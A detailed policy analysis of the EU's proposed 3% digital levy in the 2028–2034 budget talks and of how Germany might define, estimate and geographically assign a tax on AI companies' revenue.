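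European businesses opposed the charge, as Stanciuc reports in *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax* (2026). So did people who want large companies to pay more. Christoph Trautvetter of the Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit, who supports the digital levy, told Rudl that CORE was very badly designed and deserved to fail. Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, argued that a levy based on turnover was wrong for the EU budget. The German government rejected the much larger budget and the additional tax on companies.

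The payment bands show why CORE had so little support. A company with €750 million in turnover would have paid 0.1% of it, while one with €75 billion would have paid 0.001%. Like a digital services tax, the charge also did not depend on profit, so among companies with the same turnover it would have taken a larger share of profit from those with thin margins, such as food wholesalers.

CORE would also not have addressed Wildberger's complaint that foreign companies earn money in Germany without paying tax there, because it applied only to companies based in the EU and to the EU branches of foreign companies. A Californian software company selling subscriptions worth €100 million to German customers from abroad would have paid nothing, while its competitor in Munich would have paid €100,000.

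### How the digital levy came back

*In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* reports that the Commission did not risk another attempt at a digital tax in July 2025. The European Parliament brought the idea back in spring 2026. It wanted new own resources worth at least €60 billion a year. According to EP Think Tank's *EU long-term budget* (2026), it named a levy on major digital platforms as one of several alternatives in case governments rejected the Commission's ideas. The others were levies on online gambling and on gains from crypto assets, and a broader carbon charge on imports.

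Governments ignored the suggestion at first. In June, Cyprus was chairing the Council, where member states' ministers negotiate, and presented the first draft with specific figures. eucrim's *Deliberations on the New EU Long-Term Budget* notes that this draft cut the Commission's budget by only about 2% and did not mention a levy on large digital companies. Germany still argued that the spending increase was unaffordable.

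By autumn the Commission was looking for a way to rescue its company charge. In *Digitalsteuer über drei Ecken* (2026), Rudl described a media report that it wanted to rework the proposal, possibly into a digital tax that could not be called one. When Costa took over the negotiations in October, new EU-wide taxes were still among the biggest unresolved issues, according to Euronews' *Brussels goes back to the drawing board on Europe-wide taxes* (2026).

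### What Costa proposed

Costa's draft cut the Commission's budget by €204 billion, or about 10%, to roughly €1.78 trillion. The Irish Times' *António Costa revives EU digital tax proposal* (2026) points out that this would still be about a quarter more than the EU spends now. Costa also wanted to slow the repayment of the pandemic debt, and he replaced CORE with the digital levy.

Hürriyet Daily News' *EU proposes tax on Big Tech, 200 billion euro cuts* quotes the central passage of the draft, Council document ST 15692/26. Each year, companies would pay 3% of their net turnover from online advertising, intermediation (including online marketplaces) and user-generated data. As in the 2018 model, the levy would apply only to companies with turnover above €750 million worldwide and above €50 million in the EU.

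News reports differ on what counts toward the €50 million threshold. *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* describes it as all of a company's revenue in the EU. But Hürriyet Daily News reports that the draft refers to turnover from digital activities, and Stanciuc and two other reports describe the threshold the same way. A carmaker that sold cars worth €40 billion in the EU and earned €20 million from an online marketplace for used cars would owe €600,000 if all its EU revenue counted, but nothing if only its digital revenue did.

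"Digital activities" could still cover more than the three taxed services. Suppose an AI company had €200 million in EU subscription revenue and €10 million in EU advertising revenue. If subscriptions count toward the threshold, the company would owe 3% of its advertising revenue, or €300,000. If only taxed services count, as in the Commission's 2018 draft, it would owe nothing. EU governments would have to decide which revenue counts when they negotiate the detailed law.

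The levy and CORE would have affected companies very differently:

| Company | CORE | Costa's levy |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket chain with €1 billion in sales of its own goods | €750,000 | €0 |
| Irish subsidiary of an advertising platform, with €1 billion in EU advertising revenue | €750,000 | €30 million |
| Munich software company with €100 million in subscriptions | €100,000 | €0 |
| Californian software company with €100 million in subscriptions and no office in the EU | €0 | €0 |

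Costa said that the tax was "in no way directed against any particular company or country". CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, called it discriminatory because it would fall most heavily on American companies, even though the rules treat all nationalities alike. The group said the tax would also affect many European companies, including retailers and media groups that depend on advertising, and that national digital taxes had ended up costing European sellers, app developers and advertisers money. The evidence from France and Austria gives this last point some support. But American companies do not bear any part of the levy that their European customers pay, so the group's two main complaints cannot both apply to the same money.

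### How much it would raise

Costa's document does not estimate the levy's revenue separately, according to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026). Rudl puts it at €5 billion a year. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an American group that opposes the levy, gives the same annual amount, or €35 billion over seven years. Stanciuc cites an internal Commission document, first reported by the news site Rapporteur, that puts the revenue at around €5.9 billion a year.

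The French tax offers a rough check because it has the same rate and covers similar services. It is forecast to raise €881 million in 2026. France produces about a sixth of the EU's economic output, so the same tax across the EU would raise about €5.3 billion. This is only an approximation, because France counts a marketplace fee in full if either the buyer or the seller is in France.

In September, Euronews' *EU-wide digital levy might generate up to €25bn annually* (2026) had given a much higher figure. At a 3% rate, raising €25 billion would require more than €830 billion in taxed revenue, four to five times as much as the other estimates imply. The higher figure must therefore be based on a broader tax, a higher rate or both.

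Even €5 billion a year would cover only about 2% of Costa's budget. The draft also includes higher tobacco taxes and a levy on electronic waste. Costa expects all own resources, old and new, to bring in about €60 billion a year.

The levy might not raise money for the whole budget period either. Radar Digital's *EU proposes 3% tax on Big Tech and €204 billion cut* (2026) reports that it would not start automatically in 2028, because governments would first have to agree on a directive, an EU law that member states then write into their own law. Companies would start paying in January of the year after the directive's rules took effect. If governments agreed at the end of 2027 and the rules applied from January 2029, payments would start in January 2030. The levy would then run for five of the budget's seven years and raise €25 billion instead of €35 billion. The EU cannot run a deficit, so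 member states would have to cover the €10 billion difference or cut spending.

### The November summit and Germany's change of position

EU leaders met in Brussels on 26 November to negotiate from Costa's draft. They had planned two days of talks but ended them early without agreement. *Frust statt Fortschritt* (Haase, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes the failure as one everyone had seen coming.

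The budget's size and its spending on farming and regional development were bigger obstacles than the digital levy. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz had said before the summit that the budget's "overall size remains too high", at a time when nearly all member states had to put their own finances in order. French President Emmanuel Macron's office called the draft disappointing, mainly because of what it offered farmers. Seventeen southern, central and eastern European countries wanted more money for agriculture and regional development, while Germany, Sweden and three others wanted to pay less.

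Rudl writes that Merz let the summit collapse and left Brussels early on Friday, while FinanzNachrichten.de's *Merz* (2026) reports that the leaders broke it off as a group. Merz did leave early, but calling this a walkout is misleading because the leaders ended the summit jointly. Neither account connects his departure with the digital levy.

Germany appears to have moved toward supporting the levy. Rudl cites a Politico report, based on unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Germany in particular had been open to it. The Commission has said that the tax "gathers broad support", but that substantial work remained before an agreement. Neither statement commits any government. Weimer's office was much more cautious in public than Politico's sources, saying it would examine the EU plans with an open mind.

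A change of position would make sense for Germany. CORE would have charged thousands of companies across all industries, including many German manufacturers, while the digital levy would mostly charge large American platforms. As one of the largest contributors to the EU budget, Germany also benefits when the EU finds money elsewhere. Germany had been cautious mainly because of the risk of American tariffs, but Rudl reports that some European politicians considered that risk smaller after the US midterm elections in November.

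But Merz can accept a digital levy more easily within a budget deal than on its own, because he can present it as a concession in exchange for getting rid of CORE and limiting Germany's contributions. If the budget deal fails, he loses that justification, and Germany's old concern about its exports remains.

### What would have to happen before anyone paid

Costa's text proposes what leaders should agree and is not a draft law. If they accept it, they will instruct the Commission and the Council to resume work on a directive and, if possible, reach an agreement in 2027. EconoTimes reports that the Council still lists the 2018 proposals as on hold, so negotiators could return to those texts instead of starting again.

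The levy depends on three separate decisions:

- **The seven-year budget.** All 27 governments must agree, and the European Parliament must consent. Siegfried Mureșan, one of the Parliament's budget negotiators, called Costa's draft "simply unacceptable" because it cut too much.
- **The decision on own resources.** This would direct the money to the EU budget. It needs the agreement of all governments and ratification in every member state, including by the Bundestag and the Bundesrat in Germany.
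- **The digital tax directive.** This would define the taxed services and the rules for assigning revenue. It needs unanimity too, which the 2018 proposals never achieved.

Leaders could therefore approve the budget in December and still get no levy if one government blocked the directive later. The government most likely to block it might be one that cares little about the budget's revenue but a great deal about the platforms' European headquarters.

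As of 4 December 2026, EU leaders had not agreed on any part of the budget. They planned to return to it at their December summit, and Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Drama ums Geld* (2026) predicted a showdown there shortly before Christmas. Costa wanted a deal by the end of the year, partly because elections in France and elsewhere could make agreement harder in 2027. The European Council had said in June that the EU needed a deal by then to have time to pass the spending laws in 2027, so that money could reach recipients without interruption from January 2028.

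### What the levy would mean for a German AI tax

The levy would leave most of the revenue Wildberger talked about untaxed. A company that sells access to its own AI model, whether by subscription or per request, is selling its own service, not placing advertisements, connecting buyers and sellers or selling user data. The 2018 draft explicitly excluded computer programs that a company supplies itself, and Costa's list of services closely follows that draft.

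The levy would cover some AI revenue. Revenue from paid advertisements displayed next to a chatbot's answers would be taxable, and commissions on purchases that users make through the chatbot could count as intermediation. An AI company with EU revenue of €300 million from subscriptions, €60 million from advertising and €20 million from commissions would owe 3% of the €80 million from advertising and commissions. This comes to €2.4 million, or about 0.6% of its EU revenue.

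User data is harder to judge. The 2018 draft taxed the sale of data but not a company's own use of it. Rudl describes the new category more loosely, as the monetization of user data. AI companies can use people's conversations to improve the models they sell, which arguably monetizes the data. To tax that use, a tax office would have to work out how much of a €30 subscription came from other users' conversations, which seems close to impossible. That difficulty alone will probably lead governments to tax only the sale of data.

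Germany could ask the other governments to add AI services to the list when work on the directive resumes. Costa's timetable would make 2027 the obvious time to ask. But every addition needs unanimity, and a longer list would give governments that dislike the tax another reason to refuse.

The money would go to the EU budget, so it would not be available for the retraining in Germany that Wildberger suggested. Germany would still benefit indirectly. If the size of the EU budget is fixed, each euro from the levy replaces a euro of national contributions, and Germany provides a little under a quarter of those. A levy that raised €5 billion a year would therefore save Germany about €1.2 billion, which is close to what it could expect from a national tax at French or Austrian levels.

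The Bundestag could spend that saving on retraining, but it would not have to. The saving would also be hard to see, because Germany could still pay more than it does today. EconoTimes reports that under Costa's plan, average national contributions would rise from 0.80% to 0.82% of gross national income. If Germany's contribution also rose, the levy would only make the increase smaller, and a finance minister would be unlikely to present the €1.2 billion as money to spare.

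A German AI tax could probably exist alongside the levy. Stanciuc writes that the EU tax would be charged on top of the digital taxes in France, Italy and Spain, and that other governments could add their own. An advertising platform with €100 million of taxable revenue in France would then owe €3 million to France and €3 million to the EU, or 6% in total. In Austria the combined rate on online advertising would be 8%. Governments might still agree in the directive to reduce or give up their national taxes in exchange for a common one.

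Overlap would be a smaller problem for an AI tax than for Weimer's platform levy, which would tax much of the same revenue as the EU levy. Suppose an AI company earns €300 million from subscriptions and €60 million from advertising in Germany. If Germany taxed all of this revenue at 3%, the company would owe Germany €10.8 million and the EU €1.8 million, and its advertising revenue would be taxed twice. If Germany exempted revenue that the EU already taxes, the company would owe Germany €9 million, a sixth less, and none of its revenue would be taxed twice.

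## What an AI revenue tax would cover and who would pay

The EU levy would tax advertisements and commissions in chatbots but not what AI companies mainly sell, so a German tax on AI revenue would need its own definition of that revenue. The definition would determine how many companies pay and how much the tax raises. Each of the obvious definitions misses some AI revenue, taxes some of it twice, or both.

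### How AI earns money

Companies earn money from AI in at least six ways. The Commission's 2018 list of taxed services and Costa's nearly identical 2026 list clearly cover only one of them.

| Source of revenue | On the EU lists? | What a new definition would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot subscriptions | No | Whether private and business customers both count |
| Metered access for software developers | No | Whether sales to companies that resell the AI count |
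| Resale through cloud companies | No, except perhaps a commission for connecting buyer and developer | Which company owes the tax, and on what amount |
| AI built into ordinary software | No | How much of the price is for the AI |
| Advertising in chatbots | Yes | Whether to exempt revenue that the EU already taxes |
| AI that a company uses itself | No | What the AI is worth when nobody buys it |

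Advertising still makes up only about 2% of OpenAI's revenue. ChatGPT began showing advertisements in February 2026, and in August OpenAI said they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). OpenAI's total revenue was running at roughly $50 billion a year. Even the advertising revenue might go untaxed by the EU levy, which has a threshold of €50 million, or $60 million at $1.20 to the euro. If only taxed services count toward the threshold, OpenAI would owe nothing as long as less than 6% of its advertising revenue came from the EU.

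Resale is harder to tax because companies record it differently. Anthropic counts its cloud partners' sales in its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company €100 to use a model, and the cloud company passes €80 to the developer. If a 3% tax followed the companies' accounts, Anthropic would owe €3 and OpenAI €2.40 on identical sales, so the law would need its own rule on who the seller is.

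AI built into ordinary software may cause the most disputes. Cornelißen expects almost every program to contain an AI model within a few years and thinks companies and tax offices would argue permanently about what the tax covers. If a company adds an AI assistant to its €50 accounting program and raises the price to €56, the AI revenue could be the €6 difference, but that method stops working once the company no longer sells the old version. The AI revenue could also be the full €56 if the law taxes any program with AI in it, or zero if the law taxes only programs whose main purpose is AI. Legislators could instead set a fixed share, such as 10% of the price, which would be simple but inaccurate for most products.

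An insurer that trains a model to settle its own claims has no AI sales. To tax this use, the law would have to assign it a value, such as the cost of the computing power or the price of a similar service from an outside provider, neither of which is revenue in the ordinary sense.

### Three possible definitions

Under the narrowest definition, companies that train AI models would pay tax on their revenue from selling access to those models. Few companies do this, and the tax office could easily identify most of them. The EU's AI Act already defines general-purpose AI models, so German legislators could borrow its wording.

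This definition leaves a gap for models that anyone can download. A hosting company can run such a model on its own servers and sell access to it. Neither company would owe the tax, because the host didn't train the model and the developer sold nothing. Customers could then avoid the tax by switching to the host. The definition leaves another gap for developers that use a model to improve their own search engine or social network instead of selling access.

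A bill in the US House of Representatives would partly close the second gap. It would tax revenue from AI services and certain transactions between affiliated companies, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). A developer that supplied its model to a sister company could owe tax even if no outside customer paid for it.

A broader definition would cover all sales of AI services, whoever trained the model. This would include the hosting company, but it would also tax the same service several times. Suppose a developer sells €30 of AI use to a cloud company, which charges a legal software company €40 for it. The software company builds a product on it and charges law firms €100. A 3% tax on each sale would total €5.10. A company that trained its own model, ran its own data centers and sold directly to law firms would owe €3 on the same €100 sale. The tax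 would therefore favor companies like Google that train and host their own models over European software companies that rent them.

Legislators could prevent this by letting each company deduct the AI services it buys. The developer would pay tax on €30, the cloud company on €10 and the software company on €60, for a total tax of €3. The result would look much like a second VAT, limited to AI. Legislators could instead tax only the last sale, but then every seller would have to find out whether its customer resells the service.

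The broadest definition would cover any revenue earned with the help of AI. Deutschlandfunk's wording, "revenue generated with AI", could mean this. If an insurance policy costs €500 a year and AI saves the insurer €5 in claims handling, a 3% tax on the €500 would be €15. That is three times the saving, so the insurer would do better to stop using AI. Taxing only the part of the revenue that AI produced would avoid this, but company accounts don't show that part.

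Under this definition, the tax would cover nearly all business revenue as AI spreads. West Germany had a similar general turnover tax, charged at every stage of the supply chain, until the end of 1967. It replaced that tax with VAT partly because the turnover tax favored companies that made everything in-house. Wildberger spoke of "extremely high revenue from this technology", which fits the two narrower definitions much better.

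### Who would pay

The table shows which companies would have taxable revenue before any threshold applies. Mistral is a French developer of language models, Black Forest Labs is a German developer of image models, and SAP is Germany's largest software company.

| Company | Sales by model developers | All sales of AI services | Any revenue earned with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
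| Mistral, Black Forest Labs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SAP | Little, since it mostly builds in other companies' models | The AI part of its software | Potentially most of its revenue |
| Cloud company reselling models | No | Yes | Yes |
| Insurer using its own AI | No | No | Yes |

Revenue thresholds would shorten the list considerably. If Germany adopted the French thresholds of €750 million worldwide and €25 million domestically, Black Forest Labs would probably be too small to pay. Mistral might have to pay, because its management forecast revenue of about €1 billion for 2026, and it would need only 2.5% of that in Germany to reach €25 million. Cornelißen's objection that the tax would hit European developers is therefore stronger for Mistral than for Black Forest Labs.

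Whether SAP would pay depends on which revenue counts toward the worldwide threshold. If all revenue counts, SAP easily exceeds the threshold with well over €30 billion a year, and it would owe tax on its German AI revenue once that passed €25 million. If only AI revenue counts, SAP could influence whether it owes the tax by deciding how much of its software's price to attribute to AI.

A worldwide threshold of €2 billion, which French legislators approved in October 2025 but never enacted, would probably exempt Mistral and make American companies pay an even larger share of the tax. In December 2026 the Greens called for an AI tax aimed at international tech groups, with the money going to education or social insurance, according to *Grüne wollen Tech-Konzerne mit KI-Steuer belegen* (2026). Naming the companies to tax would reduce disputes, but legislators would still have to say which of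 those companies' revenue comes from AI.

### Taxing companies that lose money

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). A 3% tax on all of that revenue would have cost $0.3 billion and raised the loss to $11.2 billion. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of employee pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

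A German tax would apply only to German revenue. If Germany accounted for 4% of OpenAI's sales, the taxable amount for the quarter would be $400 million and the tax $12 million, or about 0.1% of the loss.

A tax on profit would raise nothing from OpenAI for now. Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), a catalog of American proposals, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no US federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. They could continue to pay little or none well beyond their first profitable year, since companies can usually deduct past losses from later profits.

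OpenAI could pay a revenue tax despite its losses, contrary to the usual objection that a company without profit has no income from which to pay. It already pays rent, wages and electricity bills because investors fund it, expecting later profits to repay them. A 3% tax on German sales would be so small compared with its losses that it would hardly affect the company's plans.

The objection is more serious for a smaller developer. A company with €800 million in revenue, €200 million of it in Germany, would owe €6 million a year. If it struggled to find investors, it might have to cut research to pay the tax. Germany could copy the British option that reduces or cancels the tax for groups with low or negative margins. But OpenAI would qualify too, so Germany would collect nothing from one of the companies with the highest AI revenue.

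Customers would probably bear part of the tax, since every answer from an AI model uses the developer's computing power. Competition could limit how much prices rise if some rivals were below the tax threshold. OpenAI has already cut prices on its newest models to attract business customers, according to 金融界.

### What Germany could collect

AI companies rarely publish their German sales, so an estimate has to start from worldwide revenue. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界. Adding OpenAI's $10 billion gives an annual rate of $108 billion, or €90 billion at $1.20 to the euro. The estimate also requires assumptions about how much other developers earn and how much of the total comes from Germany, which produces about 4% of world economic output.

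| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | €90bn | €90bn | €90bn |
| Added for other developers | none | 50% | 100% |
| German share | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| German AI revenue | €2.7bn | €5.4bn | €10.8bn |
| Yield of a 3% tax | €81m | €162m | €324m |

These figures use the narrowest definition and do not account for thresholds. If the tax covered all AI services sold in Germany, and those were worth three times the developers' own sales, the middle estimate would rise to about €490 million. Part of that would come from taxing the same service more than once.

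Public spending on retraining is much larger than what the tax would raise. The Federal Employment Agency and the job centers spend very roughly €3 billion a year on vocational training for adults, including benefits for the participants, with much of the money coming from unemployment insurance contributions. At the middle estimate of €162 million, the tax would add about 5% to that spending. If retraining one person costs €20,000, the tax would pay for about 8,100 people a year. The rate would have to be about 18.5% to raise €1 billion from the same taxable revenue.

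The yield could grow quickly. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about 2.6 times that of a year earlier. If German AI revenue quadrupled, a 3% tax would raise almost €650 million. But a German copy of the French or Austrian digital tax would currently raise €0.9 billion to €1.25 billion a year, roughly six to eight times the middle estimate for the AI tax. A government that mainly wants money for retraining would do better to tax online advertising and marketplaces.

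### Other ways to tax AI

The coalition kept debating an AI tax after Wildberger's retreat. By late November, Education and Family Minister Karin Prien (CDU) also supported one, and Finance Minister Lars Klingbeil (SPD) wanted the proposals examined, according to the introduction to Jirmann and Hauser's *Debatte* (2026). Merz and Economy Minister Katherina Reiche, both CDU, opposed the tax. Not all the politicians who spoke of an AI tax meant a tax on revenue.

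The main alternatives produce very different tax bills. The table compares a Californian developer with a Munich insurer. The developer makes a loss and has no taxable presence in Germany, but sells 100 trillion tokens there for €400 million. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that an AI model processes. The insurer has replaced 100 clerks, who each earned €48,000 a year, with its own AI model. The insurer processes 500 billion tokens a year, pays €60 million in wages and makes €40 million in profit.

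| Tax | Californian developer | Munich insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 3% on sales of AI services | €12m | €0 |
| €0.10 per million tokens | €10m | €50,000 |
| 1% on wages plus profit | €0 | €1m |
| Robot tax equal to the employer's lost social contributions | €0 | €1m |
| 5 percentage points more profit tax | €0 | €2m |

Only the taxes on AI sales and tokens apply to the foreign developer. The others raise more from the company that uses AI, even though Wildberger wanted to encourage AI use.

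#### A charge per unit of AI use

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a "token tax" in an interview with the news site Axios in May 2025. The government would receive about 3% of what an AI company earns each time someone uses a model, which makes the proposal close to an AI revenue tax despite its name.

A true token tax would charge by the number of tokens. It would cover free chatbots and, if companies had to meter their own servers, AI that they run for their own use. But a charge of €1 per million tokens would raise the price of a simple model from €0.50 to €1.50 and that of a €25 model by only 4%. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, so the tax on the same sentence could vary between models.

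The US House bill would charge companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher, rather than a flat amount. The token rule produces the higher tax when the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the revenue. This can happen when a company gives much of its AI away, although tokens that nobody pays for are difficult to value. A company with $500 million in AI revenue and tokens worth $1 billion would owe $20 million instead of $15 million.

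Both rates would rise automatically once US unemployment exceeded 5%. Osmonbekov reports that the money would create jobs in areas such as construction and care. A German version could bring in more money when more people needed retraining. However, unemployment can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, so the tax would also increase in an ordinary recession. Germany would also have to choose its unemployment measure carefully, because in 2025 its official rate was above 6% but the internationally comparable rate was around 4%.

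Some American politicians would rather tax the energy that data centers use, as Roll Call reports in *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Electricity is easy to measure, but a German energy tax would miss AI that runs on servers abroad and give companies a reason to build data centers elsewhere.

#### A levy on wages and profits

The SPD parliamentary group's September paper is mainly about financing social insurance. The draft listed possible sources such as gains from AI-driven productivity, an "AI dividend" and more income from capital, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *SPD-Fraktion diskutiert Übergewinnsteuer auf KI-Konzerne*. In the adopted version, which Cornelißen quotes, the group wants all working people and "further sources of income and value creation" to contribute more over time. The paper does not specify the instrument, rate or tax base.

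A levy on companies' wages and profits would fit that description. German politicians have argued about one since the 1970s, often calling it a *Maschinensteuer* (machine tax). Its great advantage is its large base. Wages and profits in Germany total roughly €3 trillion a year, so even a 0.1% levy on half of that would raise €1.5 billion, about nine times the middle estimate for a 3% AI revenue tax.

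Critics point out that the levy would also apply to companies that earn high profits from expensive equipment without using AI, such as chemical manufacturers. Supporters can answer that it would spread the cost of social insurance more evenly, and that the government could lower contributions on wages in return. But if the government used all the revenue to replace those contributions, it would have none left for retraining.

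Companies would also try to reduce the levy. Cornelißen's version charges more when profits are high relative to staff costs. To make it harder to avoid, he would average profits over several years. He would also cap the staff costs counted for each employee, so that a company with a few very highly paid people would not be charged as if it employed many.

#### A robot tax

A robot tax charges employers for replacing people with machines. It targets job losses more directly than a revenue tax does, but the tax office has to determine which workers the machines replaced. If ten clerks at an insurer retire in the same year it buys AI software, the software may have replaced all of them or none.

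Economists disagree about whether such a tax would help. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, whose 2020 study Ramzanali cites, argue that the American tax system favors capital over labor and so encourages more automation than is good for society. On that view, a tax on automation can correct that bias. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning calculate that the best tax on robots would be a modest 1% to 3.7%. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles find a case for taxing robots only until the workers who can no longer easily change occupation have retired. All three studies use models of the American economy, and the last two concern robots more than AI software, so their figures are a weak guide to a German rate.

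Janik complains in *KI-Steuer würde Fortschritt und Produktivität verteuern* that an AI tax would make productivity more expensive. Standard tax theory supports this up to a point, because taxing what businesses buy from each other can push them toward less efficient ways of working, and business customers already supply about half or more of OpenAI's revenue. But German employers pay social contributions of about 21% on top of gross wages. A 3% AI tax that replaced some of those contributions would slightly reduce the advantage that software has over employees. Janik's complaint would be harder to answer if the tax were added on top of them.

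#### Higher taxes on profits

Julia Jirmann of the Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit opposes an AI tax, although her organization supports the EU digital levy. In her exchange with Max Hauser, an editor at the magazine Surplus, she calls instead for an excess-profits tax, a tax on billionaires and international rules against profit shifting. Hauser favors an AI tax if it is designed as a tax on automation.

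An excess-profits tax would fall on the most profitable companies. Ramzanali observes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits from AI infrastructure and from products that distribute AI. If a company had €1 billion in German revenue and a 30% profit margin, and the law treated 10% as normal, a 25% tax on the excess would raise €50 million, compared with €30 million from a 3% revenue tax. But if the German subsidiary paid most of its revenue to a sister company abroad and reported a 3% margin, the excess-profits tax would raise nothing. Jirmann's plan therefore depends on her first demand, the international rules, which Germany cannot introduce alone.

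Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that if AI replaces so much work that taxes on wages no longer finance the state, governments could rely mainly on taxing consumption. Germany could do this through VAT. Raising the standard rate by one percentage point would bring in around €15 billion a year, roughly 90 times the middle estimate for an AI revenue tax. But consumers would pay most of it, including people who had lost their jobs to AI.

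## How AI revenue could be assigned to Germany

The estimates of what Germany could collect assumed that 3% to 6% of AI developers' revenue comes from Germany. A law would need a rule for working out that share. The customer who pays, the people who use the AI and the computers that run it may all be in different countries, so the choice of rule can determine whether all or none of a sale counts as German revenue.

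German legislators could borrow from two sets of rules. EU VAT law already specifies how sellers should locate the customers of digital services. *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One*, the OECD's draft treaty for the stalled plan to share out large companies' profits, sets out in detail where each kind of revenue arises.

The tests are easiest to compare on a single purchase. A software company in Munich wants to build a US developer's AI model into its bookkeeping program. It buys access from a cloud company in Luxembourg for €10 million a year. The cloud company keeps €2 million and pays €8 million to the developer's Irish subsidiary. The Munich company's program brings in €50 million in sales, 40% of it in Germany, 30% in France and 30% elsewhere. Customers in all countries use the AI functions equally. A quarter of the computing takes place in Frankfurt and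 the rest in Sweden.

### The billing address

The simplest test treats a sale as German if the billing address is in Germany. VAT uses a similar test. According to the European Commission, a service sold to a business is taxable where the customer is established, and an electronic service sold to a consumer is taxable where the consumer lives. Sellers identify business customers by their VAT numbers, which they can check in the EU's VIES database, as Tax Adviser's *Location, location* explains.

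When selling to consumers, a company needs evidence of where they live. Article 24f of the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) No 282/2011* (2011) lists the accepted evidence, including the billing address, the IP address, bank details and the country code of a SIM card. Normally two items must agree. Shortly before these rules took effect in 2015, the web developer Sharp (2014) complained that small sellers would struggle to find a third item if the first two conflicted. A large AI developer has less trouble, because it holds payment data and months of log-ins for each subscriber. Sellers who use the EU's joint VAT filing system must keep their records for ten years.

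AI developers that sell subscriptions to German consumers therefore already collect most of the information this test requires. Sellers based in the EU may charge their home country's VAT while their cross-border digital sales are below €10,000 a year, but sellers from outside the EU cannot use this exception, according to *Electronically supplied services*, guidance from Revenue, the Irish tax authority. So a Californian developer selling directly has to locate its customers from the first sale.

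A developer could keep its revenue out of Germany by selling there only through foreign cloud companies. In the example, the Irish subsidiary's direct customer is in Luxembourg, so none of its €8 million counts as German. The OECD text closes this gap. If a customer buys a service solely to resell it, the developer must use the location of the final customer, as reported by that customer or by the reseller.

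A customer that uses the service as an input to a different product counts as the final customer. The Munich company sells bookkeeping software rather than access to a model, so the whole €8 million is German. If it sold the developer's chatbot under its own brand, the developer would look through it to its customers, and Germany's share would fall to 40%, or €3.2 million. Tax offices would have to decide how much a company must add to a model for the result to count as a different product.

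The cloud company might also refuse to say where its customers are. The OECD text then lets the developer divide the revenue among countries by economic output, if it has first made reasonable efforts to get better information. With about 4% of world output, Germany would get only €320,000 of the €8 million. This would matter less across thousands of contracts, since Germany would also get 4% of the revenue from sales to customers elsewhere.

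### The location of the user's device

Another test counts revenue as German when the person using the AI is in Germany, as shown by the device's location or IP address. The Commission's 2018 draft divided advertising revenue this way. The OECD also accepts these data for online advertising, but its list for ordinary services such as software omits them and relies on the billing address, the user's profile or the dialing code of the user's phone number.

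An IP address is a usable guide to a user's location when someone opens a chatbot in a browser, but not when one program calls another. The bookkeeping program might send all its requests from a server in Amsterdam, so the developer sees a Dutch address and cannot tell whether the bookkeeper is in Hamburg or Lyon. If revenue were assigned by server location, Germany would get none. To assign it by user location, the developer would need the Munich company to report how much of the usage comes from each country. Germany would then be assigned 40% of the revenue, or €3.2 million.

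Virtual private networks (VPNs) cause similar errors, because they route a user's traffic through a server elsewhere. If a company in Stuttgart sends its employees' traffic through London, they appear to be in Britain. For paying users, the developer can check the IP address against the billing address and bank details. Few people would use a VPN to escape the tax, because even if a developer added the full 3% to German bills, a €20 subscription would cost only €0.60 more.

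Other technical signs of location can also mislead. Under the VAT rules for mobile phone services, sellers presume that customers live in the country that issued their SIM card, even if they live or use the phone elsewhere, as International Tax Review's *EU VAT on roaming services* points out. A seller needs three pieces of evidence that agree to override such a presumption, according to Avalara's *Location of customer MOSS 2015*.

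### Where a business uses the service

A billing address is less informative about where a chatbot is used when a company buys licenses for employees in several countries. Suppose a French group pays €30 a month for each of 10,000 chatbot accounts, and 4,000 of the employees who use them work in Germany. The group pays €3.6 million a year from Paris. Germany would be assigned €1.44 million of this revenue if the rule were place of use, and none if it were billing address.

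The OECD's general principle is to assign revenue from services to the place where they are used, but developers would have to find out the actual place only for their largest customers. These are customers that pay more than €20 million a year if they are among the developer's 200 largest, or more than €100 million otherwise. For them, the developer would rely on the customer's reports or the contract. If neither shows where the service is used, the developer would divide the revenue according to where all large companies from the customer's home country employ people. In that case, a German manufacturer with half its staff in China would be treated like the average large German company.

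For all other customers, the billing address or similar account data is enough, so the French group's €3.6 million would count as French. Because the Munich company is also too small for the special rule, the OECD text assigns its entire purchase to Germany.

VAT law makes a similar compromise. If a company buys a service for several branches under one contract and nobody can measure how much each branch uses, the seller may treat the head office as the customer. EU countries may also tax certain services where customers actually use and enjoy them, but only to move the place of taxation into or out of the EU, so this option would not settle a dispute between Germany and France.

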